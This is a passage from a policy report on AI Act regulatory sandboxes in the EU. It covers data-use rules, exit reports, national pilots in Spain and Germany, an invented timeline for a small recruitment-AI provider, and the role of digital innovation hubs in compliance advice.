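Article 59 allows participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. Participants must also need the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough.

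The firm must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment with restricted access, and must not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The firm must monitor the risks, keep logs, and delete the data when participation ends or the retention period expires.

Other projects need an ordinary legal basis under data protection law. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this in the recitals of the implementing act, because firms might otherwise misunderstand what a sandbox permits. The adopted recitals do not include this statement, but they do call for data protection authorities to supervise any use of personal data in a sandbox, so a participant should at least learn of this requirement before testing starts.

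The Omnibus added a separate rule, Article 4a, on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. In the text published by the European Union, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias, inside or outside a sandbox, if other data would be inadequate. The firm must apply strict security measures, give no other party access to the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The access restriction seems to prevent a firm from simply sending a sensitive data set to its hub for testing, though the hub could still review the method or try it on synthetic data.

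### The exit report and conformity assessment

At the end, the authority provides an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities successfully carried out. Under the draft, the proof also showed which legal requirements the authority had evaluated and whether the firm had completed the project. The exit report added the main regulatory problems, how the participants resolved them, lessons for similar cases and any serious incidents. The draft gave the authority up to two months after participation ended to deliver the report.

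Neither document is an approval to sell the product or creates a legal presumption that the product complies. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both positively into account, to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The provider still has to complete the assessment. It should attach the evidence behind the report, since a notified body may need the test results as well as the authority's account of them.

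How useful the exit report is depends on the product. The maker of a medical device that needs a notified body might avoid repeating some work. Among the Annex III uses, notified bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, according to the recitals of the Omnibus. Providers in areas such as recruitment carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. For them, the report is mainly useful as evidence if the market surveillance authority later asks questions.

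That authority may also learn more than the exit report contains, because the draft required the sandbox authority to give it further information on request during later checks. A firm should therefore not assume that what happens in a sandbox will stay private. However, trying to hide a serious fault from the supervisor would defeat the purpose of joining, and the firm could lose its protection.

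### EUSAiR and its pilots

EUSAiR (European AI Regulatory Sandboxes) is a project to help countries set up and run sandboxes. Its work includes guides, templates and models for cooperation with organisations such as hubs and testing facilities. It then tests these in pilots that hubs can join.

The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network advertised lessons from the first pilot cohort at the January webinar, when the second cohort was about to start. There seem to be no published figures on how many cases the pilots accepted or whether participants found compliance easier.

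A small provider can use EUSAiR's material to prepare, but should apply on the authority's own form. Under the adopted implementing act, authorities should use the common templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board and adapt them only where strictly necessary.

The adopted recitals encourage pilots even in countries that have not yet formally designated their authorities. A firm that joins such a pilot should ask about the pilot's legal status. Protection from fines depends on guidance from a national competent authority, so a pilot without one presumably cannot offer that protection.

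### The Union-level sandbox

The AI Office may set up a sandbox of its own for the systems it supervises. Its supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group has exceptions for:

- regulated products under Annex I;
- critical infrastructure;
- the administration of justice;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions.

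Most small firms build on another provider's model and will need a national sandbox. A start-up that has trained its own general-purpose model and sells a chatbot based on it could qualify for the Union-level sandbox.

The law does not oblige the AI Office to open the sandbox and sets no opening date. The law firm CMS gave 2028 as the starting year, but it was describing the earlier Omnibus proposal. A provider launching a product in 2027 should not wait for the sandbox.

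### An invented example

Suppose a firm of 20 people is developing a tool that ranks CVs for employers. The firm is building on another company's language model and has not yet sold the tool. Since the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, its requirements for high-risk systems will apply to the tool from 2 December 2027.

The firm starts at its local hub, which finds that the software works but that nobody has properly checked whether it ranks ethnic minorities lower. The CVs do not record ethnic origin. The firm and the hub decide to ask the sandbox how the firm can test for this bias and what data it may use. None of the four testing facilities covers recruitment, so the firm will have to run the tests itself, perhaps with technical help from the hub or a university. The hub also introduces the firm to an employer willing to join the application.

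Article 59 is unlikely to permit the use of the employer's old CVs, because ranking applicants for private companies is not among its public-interest areas. The firm and the employer need another legal basis for using the CVs. Article 4a might allow the firm to use data on ethnic origin for the bias test, if synthetic data would not work. The firm should raise both points with the data protection authority before it agrees to the plan.

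The firm can work out when to apply by counting back from 2 December 2027. The first two columns below do this for projects of different lengths, and the third shows what happens if the sandbox opens on the last permitted day. All three columns use the three-month limit for decisions and the draft's two-month limit for exit reports. The one month for agreeing the plan and the two months for final paperwork are assumptions.

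| Step | Six-month project | Three-month project | Three-month project, late sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm applies | 2 October 2026 | 2 January 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Authority decides | 2 January 2027 | 2 April 2027 | 2 November 2027 |
| Testing starts | 2 February 2027 | 2 May 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Testing ends | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 March 2028 |
| Exit report arrives | 2 October 2027 | 2 October 2027 | 2 May 2028 |
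| Firm completes conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 July 2028 |

On this timetable, the date for starting a six-month project has already passed. For a three-month project, the firm would have to apply by 2 January 2027, less than a month from now, to a sandbox that is already open. If its national sandbox opens on the last permitted day, the decision and the plan could take all four remaining months, and the firm would finish seven months late.

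If the authority moved faster, deciding in four weeks and writing its report in two, a firm that applied on 2 August 2027 would have about eleven weeks left for the plan, the tests and the paperwork. That might be enough for one narrow question if the firm had prepared its documentation beforehand.

The firm could also launch the tool before 2 December 2027 and rely on the exemption for systems already on the market. But under the draft's conditions, the tool could then enter a sandbox only if the firm planned a substantial modification. The exemption also may not last long for software that changes often.

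A sandbox is voluntary, and this firm can carry out its own conformity assessment without one. It should ask the authority now when applications open and how long decisions take. If it would have to wait until August 2027, it would do better to prepare its documentation with the hub's help and take the bias question directly to the authority or the Service Desk.

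## How hubs and authorities work together, and how well

In May 2026 only one of the 27 Member States had a working AI Act sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That figure may already have been out of date, because it matches the count that Ahern (2025) made in June 2025 from public announcements and lawyers' commentary, in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service was still using that count in April 2026.

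| Stage in June 2025 | Member States |
|---|---|
| Working sandbox | Spain |
| Preparations under way | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Stated intentions | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Not listed | Greece |

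Some of these countries have probably made progress since then. Finland, for example, expected its sandbox rules to be in force by February 2026. Experience with earlier sandboxes seems to help. Eight of the ten countries with an AI sandbox or a plan for one had already run a sandbox for financial technology, compared with a little over half of the 16 other countries, according to lists compiled by Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin.

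Counts also depend on what people call a sandbox. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's sandbox as operational. A month later, Ahern found no detailed Danish plan. The two sources may describe different schemes. Cullen International (2024) reported that Denmark's data protection authority would open a sandbox on data protection law for firms and public bodies working with AI. A firm could get useful advice there on personal data, but only a sandbox under the AI Act brings protection from AI Act fines.

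### Four countries

| | Spain | Germany | Denmark | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Pilot sandbox for high-risk AI | Simulated AI Act sandbox | Data protection sandbox for AI | Planned AI Act sandbox |
| In charge | Government and AESIA, the national AI agency | Federal Network Agency, federal data protection commissioner, Hessian digital ministry | Data protection authority | A single contact point, under the plans |
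| Participants | 12 projects from 44 applications | Two start-up cases | No figure given | None by June 2025 |
| Results | Guidelines on complying with the Act | Final report and a roadmap for medical AI | No AI Act results reported | None by June 2025 |

Spain took applications for its regulatory sandbox from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025 and opened the testing phase on 3 April. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's marks, and the organisers wanted a broad mix of sectors. The systems they chose included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, an early-warning system for crowds and a tool that checks job applications against the job's requirements. The data protection and medicines authorities also took part.

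The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that AESIA drew on this work for guidelines it published in December 2025. The guidelines will be more useful to most firms than the sandbox, since Spain had no room for 32 of the 44 applications. A hub could go through the guidelines with a client, though any deadlines in them predate the Omnibus.

Germany's pilot project ran from May 2025 to March 2026 and simulated a regulatory sandbox using two start-up cases, both from medical AI, according to the Federal Network Agency's own announcement, *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The resulting roadmap explains how the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation fit together, which is difficult for a small device maker to work out. The authorities were mainly trying out their own procedures. ZEVEDI (2026), a Hessian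 research centre, describes the exercise as a test of the conditions for setting up sandboxes, and its recommendations are annexed to the final report from the Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026). With only two cases, the project could not show how the same staff would handle forty.

A sandbox does not end in formal approval. Luxembourg's planners, quoted by Ahern, say their sandbox "will provide an assurance of compliance", while notified bodies will give the formal approval. An assurance from a competent authority could reassure a customer or an investor, though the Act gives it no special legal weight.

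Ahern records no agreement with a hub or testing facility in Spain, Denmark or Luxembourg, and the Bundesnetzagentur mentions none in its description of the German pilot. Informal help, such as a hub telling a client about the Spanish call, could easily have gone unrecorded. The clearest opportunity for hubs is still the EU-level EUSAiR pilots, which had room for up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026.

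A project in Baden-Württemberg comes closer to what a technically strong hub might do. *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026), from the research institute Fraunhofer IPA, describes work with 15 companies on the AI Act and the new Machinery Regulation. Fraunhofer IPA ran the project with ARENA2036, a research campus in Stuttgart, and published the results for firms with similar applications. The project uses the label *Reallabor*, which German authorities also use for an AI Act sandbox, so a firm that sees the word should ask whether a competent authority is supervising.

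### Capacity, coordination and demand

Ahern sees three weak points in the sandboxes, and the first is capacity. Staff need to understand the technology, product safety and the AI Act, and also fundamental rights, which are hard to apply to software in advance. They must also work with the regulators for data protection, equality, consumer protection and competition. Financial sandboxes have needed a lot of staff time for each participant, and there is little reason to expect AI sandboxes to need less.

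Countries can share a sandbox to spread the cost, but in June 2025 Ahern found no sign that any planned to. Sorting applicants better would help sooner. Ahern wants firms to determine whether their system is high-risk before they apply, with support from national help desks. Hubs could also do some of this sorting, leaving the authority with fewer and better-prepared cases.

Evidence from finance gives this some support. A 2020 World Bank review, cited by Ahern, concluded that sandboxes help a few selected firms, while innovation hubs and other kinds of support may reach far more small firms, and sooner. In finance, though, an innovation hub is usually a contact point inside the regulator, so its staff know what the regulator thinks, whereas staff at a European Digital Innovation Hub often have to guess. The World Bank's finding is therefore a good argument for cheap early advice, but a weaker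 one for getting it from outside the authority.

Coordination is the second problem. If two sandboxes interpret the same requirement differently, firms may pick the easier one, and a firm that followed one authority's guidance in good faith may get different guidance from another. The implementing act of November 2026 partly addresses this with common templates and equal legal effects across the EU. It cannot prevent sandbox guidance from conflicting with the technical standards, which were unfinished when Ahern was writing. For example, a sandbox might accept a method of testing for bias that the standard later rules out. Czechia has assigned the creation of its sandbox to its national standards agency, which may make such conflicts less likely.

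The third question is whether firms will want to take part. A sandbox does not relax the law or give firms a presumption of conformity, and they have to show an authority their product, including its faults. Providers that apply harmonised standards will get that presumption without having to do this. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that larger firms may prefer to rely on their lawyers and their own testing. Private companies also sell sandbox-style testing without a regulator.

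Spain offers the best evidence so far that firms want to join sandboxes, with nearly four applications for every place. Its rules also guaranteed participants permanent confidentiality for business secrets. Still, 44 applications is not many for a country of Spain's size, and a first pilot may attract unusually keen firms. Small firms probably have the most to gain, because reading and applying the standards alone could cost them more than taking part in a sandbox. Because participants remain liable for injuries, Ahern suggests compulsory insurance, which would protect injured people but add to a small firm's costs.

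Supporters of sandboxes often cite the one run by the UK's financial regulator. Firms that completed testing there received 6.6 times more investment than their peers, according to the Future of Life Institute, and authorisation took 40% less time. The regulator selected those firms, however, so they might have attracted more investment anyway. The time saving may not carry over to the AI Act, because financial firms often have to wait for authorisation before they can trade, while most providers of Annex III systems do not.

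Ahern also thinks there are now too many overlapping kinds of support, and wants the EU to audit them. The complaint is reasonable, because a founder could spend a week learning how a sandbox differs from a testing facility, a hub and a help desk, and still apply to the wrong one. A hub ought to be able to explain these differences well, even without lawyers on its staff.

### Late support and the new recommendation

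The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital firms, complains that the EU planned enforcement before the support tools existed. The dates support this complaint. Under the original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, also the deadline for national sandboxes. The Commission adopted the detailed sandbox rules three months later, on 10 November. The first grants from the 2026 call, which requires hubs to run an AI help desk, were not due to be signed until October.

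The 2026 postponement partly addresses the Alliance's objection. It puts the sandbox deadline before the date the high-risk rules apply, but only by four months for Annex III systems, and it does not by itself speed up the standards or train anyone. The objection will lose much of its force if authorities and hubs use the extra time to build up their staff, but small firms will face the same problem as before if that work starts only in the summer of 2027.

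On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, and Member States agreed on it on 4 December. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

Under the recommendation, Member States should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidentiality and the route to market after testing. The Brussels Times reports that the recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes and includes a call for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. The newspaper's account of the Council's statement doesn't mention the hubs or the AI Act.

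The recommendation will have little direct effect on AI providers because it is not binding and the new framework is meant for other areas. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon*, describes the framework as one for areas "not yet covered by EU legislation", and the AI Act already covers its own sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, still sees the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

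The recommendation could matter to a firm whose product is restricted by rules other than the AI Act. For example, the maker of a delivery robot might need an exemption from national traffic law before testing it on a pavement. A sandbox for traffic rules might grant one, but the AI Act would still apply. The part of the recommendation on collecting results and evaluating experiments may be more useful, if the authorities that run AI sandboxes draw on it.

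CybeRights (2026), a University of Florence project, calls for something similar for AI. It argues that sandboxes will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities design them to produce lessons for others. Spain's guidelines and Germany's roadmap are early examples, but neither shows whether participants ended up with compliant products.

### What the hub figures measure

The evidence on hubs bears even less directly on that question. The Commission's figure of more than 50,000 organisations served covers every kind of service, so it measures the hubs' reach rather than compliance with the AI Act.

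Hubs also ask clients to fill in a digital maturity questionnaire, which scores a firm in six areas: digital strategy, digital readiness, the human side of digitalisation, data management, automation and AI, and green digitalisation. Repeating it later shows whether the firm has changed. A better score reflects digital progress but may have little to do with legal compliance. For example, a company that buys an AI tool to screen job applicants could score higher on automation while taking on new legal duties it knows nothing about. The questionnaire is also better suited to firms that use technology than to firms that make it.

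An independent evaluation would be more convincing than the hubs' own numbers, but it would need to check whether firms classified their systems correctly and wrote adequate documentation. Auditing whether a hub spent its grant properly and delivered the promised services would not show this, and neither would surveying clients' satisfaction or comparing their sales before and after the hub helped them.

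To find out how good the hubs' advice on the Act is, researchers would have to take a sample of firms that asked for it, record how each one classified its product before and after the advice, and have a specialist check the answers. A comparison group without hub advice would show how many firms would have classified their products correctly anyway. The study would not need to be huge, because researchers would learn more about the quality of the advice from even 100 such cases than from counting another 50,000 clients.

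### Legal skill and the push for AI uptake

The network now covers all Member States and the associated countries, according to a June 2026 paper published by the Council of the EU. A small provider should therefore be able to find a hub, but the hub may not have a lawyer. Hubs have different partners and specialities. Some may have a law faculty or a compliance firm in the consortium while others have only engineers and business advisers, and the AI ACTor badge does little to distinguish between them.

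The 2026 call asks hubs to give basic information and refer firms onward, not to replace a lawyer. An engineer can do that well if they recognise when a question is beyond them. Hubs can also borrow expertise from one another. The danger is that an adviser won't realise a question has become difficult. A firm can guard against this by asking which provision the answer rests on. If the adviser cannot name one, the question should go to the Service Desk or the national authority.

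The other worry is that the Commission wants hubs to get more firms using AI, while good compliance advice sometimes means telling a client to wait, redesign the product or drop it. In 2020 the Commission favoured using the hubs to help small firms comply. Ahern reads its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan as giving priority to AI adoption instead, although the Future of Life Institute points out that the same plan has hubs helping firms get into sandboxes. Both readings can be right, but a hub with limited staff will have to choose how to divide their time between promoting adoption and helping with compliance.

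The conflict is limited, because a client that receives cautious advice still counts as a client served, and a hub that steers local firms into trouble will soon lose their trust. Authorities face a similar conflict, since the Act makes them responsible for encouraging innovation, giving guidance and punishing infringements. heise online's *Federal Network Agency launches AI helpdesk to better advise companies on usage* reported that Germany's digital minister presented the agency's help desk as a sign of business-friendly supervision. Unlike hubs, however, authorities have a legal duty to enforce the Act, which pulls them back towards caution.

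The new "EDIH Ready" catalogue could make the problem worse. A hub that has recommended a product from the catalogue has a reason to play down doubts about that product, even if the hub earns nothing from the sale. Buyers who know little about the Act may also take the label for a seal of approval.

Providers should read the call's conditions on the AI Act before applying, but even a strict condition would give buyers limited assurance. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so a recruitment tool could comply with every rule now in force without having gone through a conformity assessment. Once the rules apply, the tool's provider will need an EU declaration of conformity and a CE marking, and a catalogue listing will not replace either. Until then, a buyer can ask the provider how it has classified the product and what documentation already exists. If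 a hub recommended the product, the buyer would do well to raise any doubts about the classification with someone else.
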